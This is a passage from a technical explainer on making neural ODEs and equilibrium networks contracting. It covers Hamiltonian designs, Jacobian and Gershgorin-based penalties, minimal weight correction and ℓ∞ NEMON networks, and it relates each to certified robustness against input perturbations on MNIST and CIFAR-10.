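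These radii are distances in the input plane, so they reflect both the margin and the sensitivity of the scores. The example therefore shows that a contracting system can separate two classes and leave more room around the training points than an unconstrained one does. But it involves only six points and one network of each kind, so it cannot show how often training finds such a solution or whether the advantage extends to images.

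### One condition for every pair of inputs

The contraction condition depends only on the velocity function, so if a designer verifies it for all states, the guarantee applies to every pair of inputs, including images that nobody has collected yet.

*Contractivity of neural ODEs* (Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues, 2024) shows what such a check involves for the equation dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), where σ is an activation function applied to each coordinate. The Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ at the current state. Changing the image can change D but not A. If the slopes always lie between m and 1, for some m > 0, then checking DA for every diagonal matrix D with entries in that range is enough. This may include combinations of slopes that no trajectory produces, but Guglielmi and colleagues see no other way to guarantee the bound.

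Their analysis also covers weights that vary with time. If μ(t) is the fastest rate at which any gap can grow at time t, with negative values for shrinkage, then the dynamics multiply a gap by at most

exp(∫ μ(t) dt), with the integral taken from 0 to T

A constant rate μ = −c gives exp(−cT) again. The more general formula allows the system to expand for a while if it contracts enough at other times. For example, contraction at rate 2 for one unit of time followed by expansion at rate 0.5 for another leaves at most exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of the gap.

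The range of slopes strongly affects this bound. Guglielmi and colleagues computed it for a system with three coordinates over two units of time. With slopes of at least 0.5, the final gap could be at most 0.87 times the initial gap. With the same weights but slopes as low as 0.01, the bound rose to 3.5 times.

*Stable Neural Flows* (2020) relied on asymptotic stability, a weaker condition than contraction. It introduced neural ODEs whose trajectories move downhill on a learned energy function, and argued that the resulting stability makes a network robust to input perturbations. Zakwan and colleagues objected in 2022 that neither theory nor experiment in that paper supported the claim. Their 2025 paper gives another reason for doubt, citing a result by Rüffer and colleagues that trajectories of a convergent system can move very far apart before they come together. Contraction as the 2025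 paper defines it rules out this initial separation, so its guarantee holds at any stopping time.

### Gradients that cannot explode

Contraction also helps with a problem in training. To adjust the weights used at time s, a training algorithm must compute how a small change to the state at that time would affect the final state. These effects form the matrix ∂x(T)/∂x(s), which can become very large in a deep network and make the updates to early weights erratic. For instance, if gaps between states grow exponentially at rate 1, a small change can grow by a factor of about 22,000 over ten units of time.

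In a contracting system, a small change to the state at time s is a gap between two trajectories, and it shrinks for the remaining T − s units of time. Therefore

‖∂x(T)/∂x(s)‖ ≤ exp(−c(T − s)) ≤ 1

Zakwan and colleagues proved a bound of this form for their Hamiltonian networks in 2022. It holds for any depth T and any weights, as long as the system satisfies their contraction condition. The theorem rules out growth caused by passing through many layers, but it does not bound the full gradient's other factors, which come from the readout and the direct effect of the weights on the velocity.

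They checked the result on a 16-layer network that learned to separate two classes of points arranged in circles. Throughout training, the norm of the matrix stayed between 0.32 and 1, and the trained network classified 99.12% of the test points correctly. The theorem gives the upper limit but no lower limit. The researchers set the constant that controls the guaranteed contraction rate to one billionth, so the theorem ensured little more than a norm of at most 1.

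Stronger contraction can make a network hard to train because gradients vanish. With c = 1 and T = 10, at most 0.005% of a change to the starting state reaches the final state, and the gradient for the earliest weights shrinks by the same factor. Ehrhardt and colleagues illustrate vanishing gradients with an ordinary 12-layer network that reached only 51% test accuracy on a two-class problem. A designer who wants both a small L and a trainable network therefore has to keep cT moderate.

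### What the argument assumes

The inequalities are simple, but applying them to a real classifier requires five assumptions:

- The encoder and readout have finite Lipschitz constants, and the designer knows an upper bound on each. Some common components fail this requirement. Brau and colleagues note that standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite constant.
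- The margin survives. The dynamics bring different classes closer together as well as shrinking perturbations, and the scores must still differ by enough at time T.
- The norms match. The perturbation, the encoder, the dynamics and the readout all use the same measure of distance, or else conversion factors multiply L. For attacks measured in the ℓ∞ norm, *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) offers neural ODEs designed for contraction in that norm.
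- The computer solves the differential equation exactly, or takes steps small enough to preserve the contraction.
- The system contracts wherever perturbed inputs take it, including states that no training image reaches and the states that lie between a clean trajectory and a perturbed one.

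## How neural ODEs are made contracting

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its classification errors, which does not by itself keep the eigenvalues of J + Jᵀ negative. Designers therefore have to impose contraction by choosing a velocity function that contracts for any weights, adding a penalty to the training loss, or correcting the weights after training.

### An energy function with friction

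In 2022, Zakwan and colleagues took their velocity function from Hamiltonian mechanics, which describes a physical system through its energy H:

dx/dt = (Ω − γI)∇H(x, t)

Here ∇H is the gradient of the energy with respect to the state, Ω is a fixed antisymmetric matrix (the paper's J), and γ is a positive number. The Ω term moves the state at right angles to the gradient, which keeps the energy constant, as in a pendulum without friction. The γ term adds damping by moving the state against the gradient, which lowers the energy.

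The network learns the energy function itself:

H(x, t) = Σᵢ g((Kx + b)ᵢ) + ½ xᵀ(LᵀL + κI)x

The derivative of g is the activation σ. The weights K, L and b may vary with time, and κ is a small positive constant. The gradient is Kᵀσ(Kx + b) + (LᵀL + κI)x, so the velocity function computes an ordinary layer σ(Kx + b), multiplies it by Kᵀ and adds a linear term.

A system can lose energy without contracting. Take the energy ½(x₁² + 3x₂²) and let Ω be [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]:

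dx₁/dt = −γx₁ + 3x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 3γx₂

The energy falls for every positive γ, but the system contracts only when γ is above 1/√3, or about 0.58. At γ = 0.5, the eigenvalues of J + Jᵀ = [[−2γ, 2], [2, −6γ]] are 0.24 and −4.24, so some gaps grow at first. At γ = 1, they are −1.17 and −6.83, and the system contracts with rate 0.59. The threshold is above zero because the energy curves three times as sharply along x₂ as along x₁. If the curvature were equal in all directions, Ω would only rotate gaps, and any positive damping would make the system contract.

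The same reasoning gives a bound for the whole network. A small gap δ obeys dδ/dt = (Ω − γI)Qδ, where Q = KᵀDK + LᵀL + κI is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy and D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ. The eigenvalues of Q are the curvatures, and they lie between two numbers q₁ and q₂ that depend on the weights. Split Q into βI, where β = (q₁ + q₂)/2 is the midpoint, and a remainder with norm at most αβ, where α = (q₂ − q₁)/(q₂ + q₁). The midpoint shrinks the gap at rate γβ. The remainder can stretch it at a rate of at most αβ√(γ² + ω²), where ω is the norm of Ω. The system therefore contracts if

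γ > ω √(α² / (1 − α²))

In the example α is 1/2 and ω is 1, which gives the threshold of 0.58 exactly.

Zakwan and colleagues' theorem asks for slightly more damping. It replaces α² in this formula with α² + ε for some positive ε small enough that the sum stays below 1. The paper then calls ε the contraction rate, which cannot be right in the usual sense: doubling the energy function makes every trajectory run twice as fast, but leaves α and ε unchanged. The correct rate follows from a later theorem in the same paper, on the sensitivity of the final state to earlier ones:

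c = εβ(γ² + ω²) / (2γ)

For the example with γ = 1, ε is 0.25 and this formula gives c = 0.5, a little below the true 0.59.

### Updating the damping during training

The required damping depends on K and L, which change at every training step, so Zakwan and colleagues adjust it as they train. In each iteration, they compute the loss with the current weights and γ, update the weights by backpropagation, and then recompute q₁ and q₂ and reset γ and ε to satisfy the bound. They have no proof that this procedure converges, but it did in all their experiments. The network is contracting after every reset of γ, so training can stop at any of those points.

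The recomputation needs only the smallest eigenvalue of LᵀL and the largest eigenvalues of LᵀL and KᵀK, not the training images. Since q₁ and q₂ must hold at all times from 0 to T, the layer with the largest weights sets the damping for the whole network.

The constant κ makes the guarantee possible when L is zero. An activation such as tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, so the term KᵀDK can almost vanish and leave the energy with almost no curvature. κ ensures a minimum curvature, but a small κ gives a weak guarantee. For their MNIST networks, Zakwan and colleagues set L to zero and κ to 0.0004. If the largest eigenvalue of KᵀK is 1, the curvatures range from 0.0004 to 1.0004, and γ must exceed 25. Even with γ = 50, the guaranteed contraction rate is only about 0.015. Their deepest MNIST network had 12 layers with a step of 0.1, so T was 1.2, and at that rate up to 98% of a gap could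 remain. Gaps in directions where the energy curves more sharply may shrink much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Setting γ to 50 would also require Euler steps shorter than 0.04.

Setting Ω to zero removes the lower bound on γ altogether. With L = 0 and γ = 1 the equation becomes

dx/dt = −Kᵀσ(Kx + b) − κx

The equation's Jacobian, −KᵀDK − κI, is symmetric with no eigenvalue above −κ, so the system contracts at rate κ for any K. The state moves downhill on the energy surface. Several earlier architectures omit the κ term, so they guarantee only that distances between trajectories never grow, not that they shrink. Including Ω also allows rotating motion but requires extra damping.

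### A penalty on the Jacobian

The Hamiltonian formula restricts what the velocity function can look like, and Zakwan and colleagues found that extending it to other neural ODEs, including convolutional ones, was not straightforward. In Zakwan and colleagues' 2025 paper, the designer can instead keep almost any smooth velocity function and add a term to the training loss. The target condition is

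J + Jᵀ ≺ −ρI

for a chosen positive ρ. For every training image and every step of the solver, the penalty takes the state that the network has reached, computes the largest eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ there, and adds

max(0, λ_max(J + Jᵀ) + ρ)

to the loss. The term is zero where the condition holds and grows with the size of the violation.

A system meeting this condition is guaranteed to contract with rate ρ/2, not ρ as the paper states. As in the derivation of contraction, δᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δ is the rate of change of the *squared* gap. The condition therefore makes the squared gap decay at least as fast as exp(−ρt), and the gap itself at least as fast as exp(−ρt/2). For example, dx/dt = −0.6x meets the condition with ρ = 1, because J + Jᵀ is −1.2, but its gaps shrink as exp(−0.6t), which is slower than exp(−t).

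With the paper's settings of ρ = 2 and T = 0.1, the corrected rate guarantees that a network meeting the condition everywhere reduces a gap to at most 90% of its initial size. The stated rate implies 82%.

The penalty takes a lot of computation. A state with 8 channels of 28 by 28 values has 6,272 coordinates, so its Jacobian has about 39 million entries. With ten solver steps for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images, one pass through the data would require computing 600,000 such matrices and finding an eigenvalue for each. The penalty also applies only at the states that training images reach, so even a value of zero gives contraction only near those states. Zakwan and colleagues consider this an advantage because it constrains the network less than requiring contraction everywhere. Their image experiments use a different penalty that takes less computation and never computes the Jacobian.

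### A test that uses only the weights

The cheaper method applies to neural ODEs of the form

dx/dt = σ(Wx + b)

where the slope of σ always lies between two positive numbers m and M. The Jacobian is DW, with the current slopes on the diagonal of D. The condition J + Jᵀ ≺ −ρI then says that the symmetric matrix

S = −ρI − DW − WᵀD

has only positive eigenvalues, whatever slopes D contains.

Gershgorin's disc theorem gives a simple way to check the signs of eigenvalues. Suppose Sv = λv, and let vᵢ be the entry of v with the largest absolute value. In row i of this equation, (λ − Sᵢᵢ)vᵢ equals the sum of Sᵢⱼvⱼ over all j other than i. Dividing by vᵢ leaves ratios vⱼ/vᵢ of absolute value at most 1, so λ differs from Sᵢᵢ by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in row i. Each eigenvalue therefore lies in a disc centred on some diagonal entry. If S is symmetric, its eigenvalues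 are real and each disc becomes an interval. All the eigenvalues are then positive if every diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

The diagonal entries of S are −ρ − 2dᵢWᵢᵢ, where dᵢ is the slope at neuron i. The others are −dᵢWᵢⱼ − dⱼWⱼᵢ. The slopes vary with the state, so Zakwan and colleagues take the worst value on each side. Wᵢᵢ has to be negative, which makes the diagonal entry smallest when dᵢ = m. The row sum cannot exceed its value with all slopes equal to M. The test is therefore

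−ρ − 2mWᵢᵢ > M Σ_{j≠i} (|Wᵢⱼ| + |Wⱼᵢ|) for every neuron i

The training penalty adds up the amounts by which the neurons fail this test. It rises more steeply for positive diagonal weights, because a neuron with one can never pass. Computing the penalty takes a few sums over the weights and no images. If every neuron passes, the system contracts with rate ρ/2 at every state, including those far from the training data.

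The test excludes activations whose slope has no positive lower bound, such as ReLU and tanh. For these, m is zero, so the left side is −ρ and no weights can pass. Zakwan and colleagues used a smooth relative of ReLU, 0.1x + 0.9 log(1 + eˣ), whose slope stays between 0.1 and 1.

### How conservative the test is

Take two neurons with slopes between 0.1 and 1, ρ = 2, and both off-diagonal weights equal to 0.5. The right side of the test is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The left side is −2 − 0.2Wᵢᵢ, so each diagonal weight must satisfy

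Wᵢᵢ < −15

which is 30 times the size of the weights that connect the neurons.

Much of this requirement is unavoidable. Even with no connections, a single neuron whose slope can fall to 0.1 needs a weight below −10 to contract with rate 1. Checking the two-neuron matrix directly for all combinations of slopes shows that −10.5 is enough. The connections therefore lower the required weight by only 0.5, but the test lowers it by 5. One reason is that the test uses two slopes for the same neuron at once, 0.1 for its effect on itself and 1 in the off-diagonal terms. Gershgorin's theorem also ignores the signs of the off-diagonal entries and how they combine.

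Passing the test can also force far more contraction than the designer wanted. With diagonal weights of −15, the two-neuron system contracts at rate 1.45 where both slopes are 0.1, but at rate 14.5 where both are 1. At the higher rate, differences between classes would shrink by a factor of about two million in one unit of time. Over the T = 0.1 used in the 2025 experiments, they would shrink to about 23% of their original size.

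Zakwan and colleagues also describe a version that passes by design. It adds a correction to each diagonal weight so that the test holds with a small surplus τ. Written out, the resulting weight is

Wᵢᵢ = −(ρ + τ + M Σ_{j≠i} (|Wᵢⱼ| + |Wⱼᵢ|)) / (2m)

The original diagonal weight cancels out, so the off-diagonal weights determine how strongly each neuron damps itself. In the two-neuron example, the formula gives −15 − 5τ. Every network trained this way contracts, but none can use a smaller diagonal weight, even where the exact condition would allow one.

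### From weights to convolution filters

A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small patch of the image, using the same filter at every position. It is still a linear operation, so one could write it as a matrix W and apply the test. For the 6,272-coordinate state, W would again have 39 million entries, nearly all zeros or repeated copies of the filter values.

Zakwan and colleagues avoid building the matrix with a lemma from earlier work on NAIS-Net, another network designed for stability. Consider filters of 3 by 3 values that preserve the image size, with one filter for each pair of input and output channels. A pixel affects its own next value only through the centre of the filter from its channel to itself. That centre value is therefore the diagonal entry of W for every pixel in the channel. The sum of absolute values along a row of W is at most the sum over all filters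 leading into the channel, and a column sum is at most the sum over all filters leading out of it. (Rows for pixels at the edge of the image have smaller sums, because part of the filter falls outside.)

The test for channel d then becomes

−ρ − 2m·C_d > M (F_in + F_out − 2|C_d|)

where C_d is the centre value, and F_in and F_out are the sums of absolute filter values into and out of the channel. One inequality per channel replaces one per pixel, so 8 inequalities cover all 6,272 coordinates. Filters of 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 values work in the same way.

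The test's conservatism matters more when there are many connections. With 8 channels, 72 filter values lead into each channel and 72 lead out. Both sets include the centre value, and 142 values remain without it. If their absolute values average 0.05, they sum to 7.1, and with ρ = 2 and slopes between 0.1 and 1 the centre value has to be below −45.5. During training, the penalty competes with the classification loss, so the final filters may violate the condition. The network has a guarantee only if they pass the test.

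### Correcting the weights of a trained network

Gershgorin's theorem can overestimate the worst-case growth rate, which a designer could avoid by computing that rate directly. For dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), where the slopes of σ lie between m and 1, Guglielmi and colleagues search for the diagonal matrix of slopes D that maximises the growth rate μ(DA), which is half the largest eigenvalue of DA + AᵀD. They start from some D and adjust each slope in the direction that raises this eigenvalue. Except in special cases, the search ends with every slope at either m or 1.

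The search runs during training. After each gradient step, the algorithm checks whether μ(DA) can be positive. If it can, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the identity from A, lowering every diagonal weight by the same amount, until μ(DA) can no longer be positive. The target is a growth rate of zero, so gaps between trajectories cannot grow but need not shrink.

A uniform shift can change A more than necessary. Suppose A is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and the goal is to lower the worst growth rate from 3 to 1. Subtracting 2 from both entries achieves this, but it also makes the second coordinate contract instead of expand. Changing only the 3 to a 1 would have been enough.

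De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, look for the smallest such change. Given a target growth rate δ, they seek the matrix Δ with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) for which the worst growth rate of D(A + Δ) equals δ. Their algorithm has two levels:

- The inner level fixes the size of Δ and improves its direction. It finds the worst slopes for the current matrix, identifies all growth rates above δ, and turns Δ in the direction that lowers them fastest.
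- The outer level adjusts the size. It starts with a change that is too small and enlarges it by a form of Newton's method until no growth rate exceeds δ. Each step roughly halves the remaining distance to the right size.

The inner level starts its search for the worst slopes from the previous answer, because repeating the full search every time would be slow. It switches individual slopes between m and 1 when the gradient shows that the other value is worse.

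De Marinis and colleagues first train an ordinary network, then correct A and freeze it. They then retrain the other layers, holding the norm of the encoder's weights at its earlier value and the norm of the readout's weights at 1. Retraining roughly doubles the training time. The correction takes a few seconds for 64 neurons and several minutes for 1,000.

The target δ is usually positive, so the corrected network is not contracting. De Marinis and colleagues argue that strict contraction can reduce accuracy too much. They choose δ by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on held-out training images. With δ = 1 and T = 1, for example, the dynamics could enlarge a gap by a factor of at most 2.7, compared with about 105 for the unconstrained MNIST network.

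Even this limit depends on finding the true worst case. The growth rate is a convex function of the slopes, so it can have several local maxima, each at a different combination of extreme slopes. A gradient search may stop at a lower one and underestimate the worst-case growth rate. De Marinis and colleagues give a three-neuron matrix for which the growth rate has two local maxima. Checking every combination of extreme slopes finds the true maximum for three neurons, but is impractical for 64 neurons, which have 2⁶⁴ combinations. The Gershgorin test errs in the opposite direction, since it may reject a contracting network but never accepts one that fails to contract.

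### What the correction changes

A companion paper by De Marinis and colleagues, on approximation, bounds how far the correction can move the network's output. Suppose the original network is within η of the function it should compute. After the correction, and before any retraining, the error over one unit of time is at most

η + R‖Δ‖(exp(δ) − 1)/δ

where ‖Δ‖ is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector and R is the largest norm that the original state reaches. The correction changes the velocity by at most R‖Δ‖ at each moment, and the resulting gap then grows or shrinks at rate δ. The final factor is 1.72 for δ = 1 and 0.63 for δ = −1. A lower target thus makes the network forget the change in velocity sooner, but it also requires a larger Δ.

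The paper also shows that limiting the growth rate alone does not restrict which functions such networks can approximate. Fixing the norms of the encoder and readout as well does restrict what the networks can approximate. For example, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 5 that approximates f(x) = 10x on the interval from −1 to 1 has an error of at least 5 somewhere on that interval.

### Limiting growth without contraction

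Purohit (2023), in *Ortho-ODE*, limits the size of the velocity function's response to its input. The method builds the function from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the length of every vector. It produces them with the Cayley transform, which turns any antisymmetric matrix B into an orthogonal matrix

U = (I − B)(I + B)⁻¹

Inverting a full convolution matrix would be too slow, so the method uses a Fourier transform to split the convolution into many small matrices, one for each spatial frequency, and makes each one orthogonal.

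If the activations have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the velocity function. By Grönwall's inequality, the gap between two trajectories then grows by at most a factor of exp(T). Purohit relates this result to contraction theory, but an ordinary Lipschitz constant is not enough to determine whether gaps grow or shrink. The Cayley transform can produce the matrix for dx/dt = x but not the one for dx/dt = −x, because it cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. Purohit reports that Ortho-ODE was the slowest method compared, because of its Fourier transforms, and did not consistently outperform the others.

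Kuehn and Wöhrer instead penalise the expansion that they measure along training trajectories. They compute the matrix Y(t) = ∂x(t)/∂x(0), which shows how a small change to the starting state affects the state at time t. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

λ(t) = (1/t) ln ‖Y(t)‖

and gives the average rate at which the fastest-growing perturbation has grown so far. In a contracting system it is at most −c for every t. It also detects temporary growth that eigenvalues miss. For the earlier two-coordinate system whose eigenvalues are both −1, λ(1) is about 1.31.

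In networks trained to separate two classes in the plane, the exponent is largest along a ridge at the boundary between the classes. Kuehn and Wöhrer's penalty lowers this ridge by pushing the exponents toward zero. They apply it only to the early part of the dynamics, which takes less computation than differentiating through the whole trajectory a second time. An exponent of zero means the perturbation keeps its size, so this method does not aim for contraction either. It controls growth around the training points and gives no bound elsewhere.

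### Guarantees and costs compared

| Method | Guarantee | Where it holds | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian network | Contraction, possibly very slow | All states | Extreme eigenvalues of the weight matrices at each update |
| Jacobian penalty | Contraction with rate ρ/2 if the penalty reaches zero | Near the sampled states | One Jacobian and eigenvalue per image and solver step |
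| Weight or filter penalty | Contraction with rate ρ/2 if the final weights pass the test | All states | Sums of absolute weights |
| Diagonal weights set by formula | Contraction with rate ρ/2 | All states | Sums of absolute weights |
| Shift after each gradient step | No growth, if the search finds the worst slopes | All states | A search for the worst slopes at each step |
| Minimal weight perturbation | Growth of at most exp(δT), if the search finds the worst slopes | All states | About twice the training time |
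| Ortho-ODE | Growth of at most exp(T) | All states | Fourier transforms and matrix inverses in every layer |
| Lyapunov exponent penalty | None | – | Derivatives along the early part of training trajectories |

Only the Hamiltonian network and the diagonal formula ensure contraction without a check of the trained weights. For a network trained with the weight or filter penalty, this check takes little computation. The designer computes the sums once after training and finds the largest ρ for which every neuron or channel satisfies the condition. If that ρ is positive, ρ/2 can serve as c in the bound for the whole network.

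## The case for contraction when the input acts throughout the computation

In a recurrent or equilibrium network, the input acts on the state at every moment, so a perturbation to the input continues to have an effect even after the effect of the starting state has died out. The contraction theorem compares trajectories of a single equation, but a clean image u and a perturbed image v produce two different equations, dx/dt = f(x, u) and dy/dt = f(y, v). If both systems settle, they generally reach different equilibria, and an argument for robustness has to bound the distance between them.

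### The bound for a perturbed input

Suppose that the system contracts with rate c for every fixed input, and that changing the input by d changes the velocity by at most ℓd at any state. The difference between the two velocities splits into two parts:

f(x, u) − f(y, v) = [f(x, u) − f(y, u)] + [f(y, u) − f(y, v)]

The first bracket compares two states under the same input. By the one-sided Lipschitz condition, its inner product with x − y is at most −c|x − y|². The second bracket compares two inputs at the same state, so its length is at most ℓ|u − v|. Together they give

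d/dt |x − y| ≤ −c|x − y| + ℓ|u − v|

The gap shrinks at rate c while the difference between the inputs keeps pushing the states apart. If the inputs never differ by more than d, solving this inequality gives

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ exp(−ct) |x(0) − y(0)| + (ℓ/c)(1 − exp(−ct)) d

Control engineers call this an incremental input-to-state bound. The first term is the bound from the contraction theorem. The second term starts at zero and rises toward (ℓ/c)d. In the earlier example dx/dt = −x + u, both c and ℓ are 1, so a change in u eventually moves the state by the same amount.

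A longer computation reduces the effect of a perturbation in a neural ODE, but here it gives the perturbation time to reach its full effect. Running the system faster does not help either, because doubling the velocity function doubles both c and ℓ. Robustness depends on their ratio, so a contraction rate alone is a poor measure of it.

The same reasoning works for discrete steps. If each update multiplies gaps between states by at most ρ and adds at most ℓd, the total effect is at most ℓd(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = ℓd/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and ℓ = 1, a change to one frame of a video leaves at most about 12% of its initial effect after 20 more frames. A change of the same size to every frame can build up to an effect ten times that size. Contraction therefore protects a recurrent network better against a brief disturbance than against a persistent one.

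When the input is constant, letting t go to infinity shows that the equilibrium x*(u) has a Lipschitz constant of at most ℓ/c. For a changing input, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues show in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation* that, once the effect of the starting state has faded, the state trails the moving equilibrium by at most ℓ/c² times the speed of the input. For dx/dt = −2x + u with u rising at speed 1, the equilibrium is u/2 and the state settles 1/4 behind it, which equals the bound.

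### A contracting network that amplifies

Much of this literature studies the firing-rate equation

dx/dt = −x + Ψ(Wx + Bu)

where Ψ applies an activation function to each coordinate, W holds the weights between neurons and B holds the weights from the input. At equilibrium the state satisfies x* = Ψ(Wx* + Bu), which is the equation of an equilibrium network.

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never have a slope steeper than 1, so Ψ cannot enlarge a difference. A gap between two states changes the term Ψ(Wx + Bu) by at most ‖W‖ times the gap, while the term −x shrinks the gap at rate 1. The system therefore contracts with rate at least 1 − ‖W‖ when ‖W‖ is below 1. Its sensitivity ℓ to the input is at most ‖B‖, so the equilibrium moves by at most

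‖B‖ / (1 − ‖W‖)

times the change in the input. With ‖W‖ = 0.9 and ‖B‖ = 1, the bound is 10.

A single ReLU neuron with W = 0.9 and B = 1 reaches this bound. For positive u, its equilibrium satisfies x = 0.9x + u, so x = 10u, and a perturbation of 0.1 in u moves the equilibrium by 1. The system contracts with rate 0.1 throughout, but it still amplifies the perturbation because the neuron feeds 90% of its activity back to itself and these contributions add up.

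With W = −0.9, the same neuron settles at u/1.9, so it roughly halves a perturbation. The bound based on ‖W‖ is still 10, because a norm ignores the sign of the feedback. The one-sided measure μ from contraction theory accounts for the sign, and much of the work on robust equilibrium networks replaces ‖W‖ with something closer to μ(W).

### One output and a way to compute it

An equilibrium network's equation may have no solution or more than one, which is a more basic problem than sensitivity. For a ReLU neuron with W = 2 and B = 1, the equation is x = max(0, 2x + u), which has no solution at u = 1. At u = −1 it has two solutions, 0 and 1, so the label could depend on where the solver starts.

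If the system dx/dt = −x + Ψ(Wx + Bu) contracts, it has exactly one equilibrium for each u, and the network has exactly one output. Contraction also supplies a method for finding it. Repeatedly applying x ← Ψ(Wx + Bu) can fail even when the solution is unique. With W = −3 and Bu = 4, the solution is 1, but the iteration from 0 alternates between 4 and 0 forever. Averaging each new value with the old one solves the problem:

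x ← (1 − α)x + αΨ(Wx + Bu)

This is an Euler step of length α for the firing-rate equation, so repeating it converges when the equation contracts and α is small enough. In the example, the iteration reaches the solution in one step when α = 1/4.

Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, derived limits on how large α may be. Their result for an arbitrary norm permits only very short steps, but in a weighted ℓ∞ norm α can be as large as 1/(1 + s), where s is the strength of the strongest negative self-connection, or zero if there is none. The guarantees on convergence speed both depend on a condition number, which measures how hard the equation is to solve. If this number is 10, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 66 steps under the ℓ∞ guarantee and about 2,900 under the general one. Training benefits too, because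 the gradient is found by solving a similar equation that contracts under the same condition.

Bullo's group thus obtains three things from one property: a unique output, a solver that is certain to converge and an explicit bound on how far a perturbation can move the output. The unique output and certain convergence are useful even if nobody attacks the network.

### Building the network in the ℓ∞ norm

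Jafarpour and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ norm because many attacks change every pixel slightly. An ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant bounds the effect of such changes directly, whereas an ℓ2 constant must first be multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 55 for a 32-by-32 colour image from CIFAR-10.

Their network, which they called NEMON (for "non-Euclidean monotone operator network"), has to satisfy

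μ∞(W) ≤ γ

for some γ below 1, where μ∞ is the ℓ∞ logarithmic norm, the largest row total with only the off-diagonal entries made positive. This means that the total strength of the connections into a neuron from other neurons must be less than 1 plus the neuron's damping of itself. An earlier design by El Ghaoui and colleagues required ‖W‖∞ to be below 1, which counts a neuron's self-damping as if it were amplification. NEMON's condition allows self-damping of any strength.

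The activations cause no difficulty in this norm. At any state, the Jacobian of the firing-rate equation is −I + DW, where D contains the current slopes, all between 0 and 1. Each slope multiplies a whole row of W, so it multiplies that row's total by the same number. The worst case for each row is then a slope of either 0 or 1, which gives a contraction rate of

c = 1 − max(μ∞(W), 0)

Guglielmi and colleagues search through combinations of slopes in the Euclidean norm, but that search is unnecessary here. The term −x keeps the system contracting even where the activation is flat, so ReLU and tanh are also acceptable, though the Gershgorin test for dx/dt = σ(Wx + b) excludes them.

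To keep the condition true during training, Jafarpour and colleagues let training adjust an unrestricted matrix T and compute the weights from it:

W = T − diag(row sums of |T|) + γI

Every T gives an admissible W, and all admissible W can be obtained this way. For example, with γ = 0.95 and T = [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]], each diagonal weight is −0.5 + 0.95 = 0.45, and each row sums to 0.95. If a diagonal entry of T is negative, the corresponding neuron damps itself more than the condition requires.

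The scores are y = Cx* + Eu, where C is the readout and E is a direct connection from the image to the scores. (The paper calls it D.) The whole network then has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most

L = ‖B‖ ‖C‖ / (1 − max(μ∞(W), 0)) + ‖E‖

If ‖B‖ and ‖C‖ are 1 and E is zero, μ∞(W) = 0.95 gives L = 20, and a margin of 1 certifies the label against changes of up to 0.025 per pixel. If μ∞(W) is at or below zero, L is 1 and the same margin certifies the label against changes of up to 0.5. The direct connection matters because perturbations that pass through it bypass the contracting part of the network.

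### Results from 2021

On MNIST, Jafarpour and colleagues compared NEMON with El Ghaoui's design and with MON, a monotone operator network that Winston and Kolter introduced in 2020. MON uses the Euclidean condition μ₂(W) < 1. Each network had 100 neurons and trained for ten passes through the data. Over five runs, the average best accuracy was 97.72% for NEMON, 97.62% for MON and 97.21% for El Ghaoui's design. NEMON's constraint therefore caused little loss of accuracy relative to the alternatives, though all three networks were small even for 2021.

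Adding λ times an upper bound on L to the training loss lowered L by a factor of about 100 at λ = 10⁻⁵. It also made the networks more robust to an attack that moves each pixel toward its inverted value without using any information about the network. The larger λ was, the more slowly accuracy fell under this attack.

Results differed under FGSM, which does use the network's gradients. The NEMON networks with λ = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ were less robust than all the others tested, including MON and NEMON with no penalty. The one with λ = 10⁻⁵ also seemed to tolerate random noise less well than the unpenalised network. Only values of λ of about 0.003 and above improved robustness to FGSM, and they lowered accuracy on clean images. PGD attacks gave similar results. L is only an upper bound on sensitivity, so lowering it need not lower the sensitivity that an attack exploits, and margins can shrink at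 the same time.

Results improved when the researchers removed the direct connection and lowered the limit on μ∞(W) from 0.95 to 0.05. This cut the largest possible value of 1/(1 − μ∞(W)) from 20 to about 1.05. A penalty of λ = 10⁻⁴ now made the network much more robust to FGSM with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but larger penalties reduced both robustness and clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared convolutional versions of NEMON and MON with 81 channels. Under an FGSM attack of 0.1, NEMON without a penalty classified 39% of images correctly and MON 35%. With a penalty of λ = 10⁻⁴, NEMON's clean accuracy fell to 66%, below that of both unpenalised networks, but under an attack of 0.15 it classified 29% correctly, compared with 24% for MON. NEMON also had much better certificates, partly because of the choice of norm. The researchers had only an ℓ2 bound for MON and multiplied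 it by 55 to convert it to ℓ∞.

### Choosing the Lipschitz bound first

Ian Manchester's group at the University of Sydney picks a value of L first and trains only networks that satisfy that bound, rather than ensuring contraction and then calculating L. The group introduced this approach in 2020 with Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks (LBEN), and later extended it to ordinary layered networks and recurrent ones.

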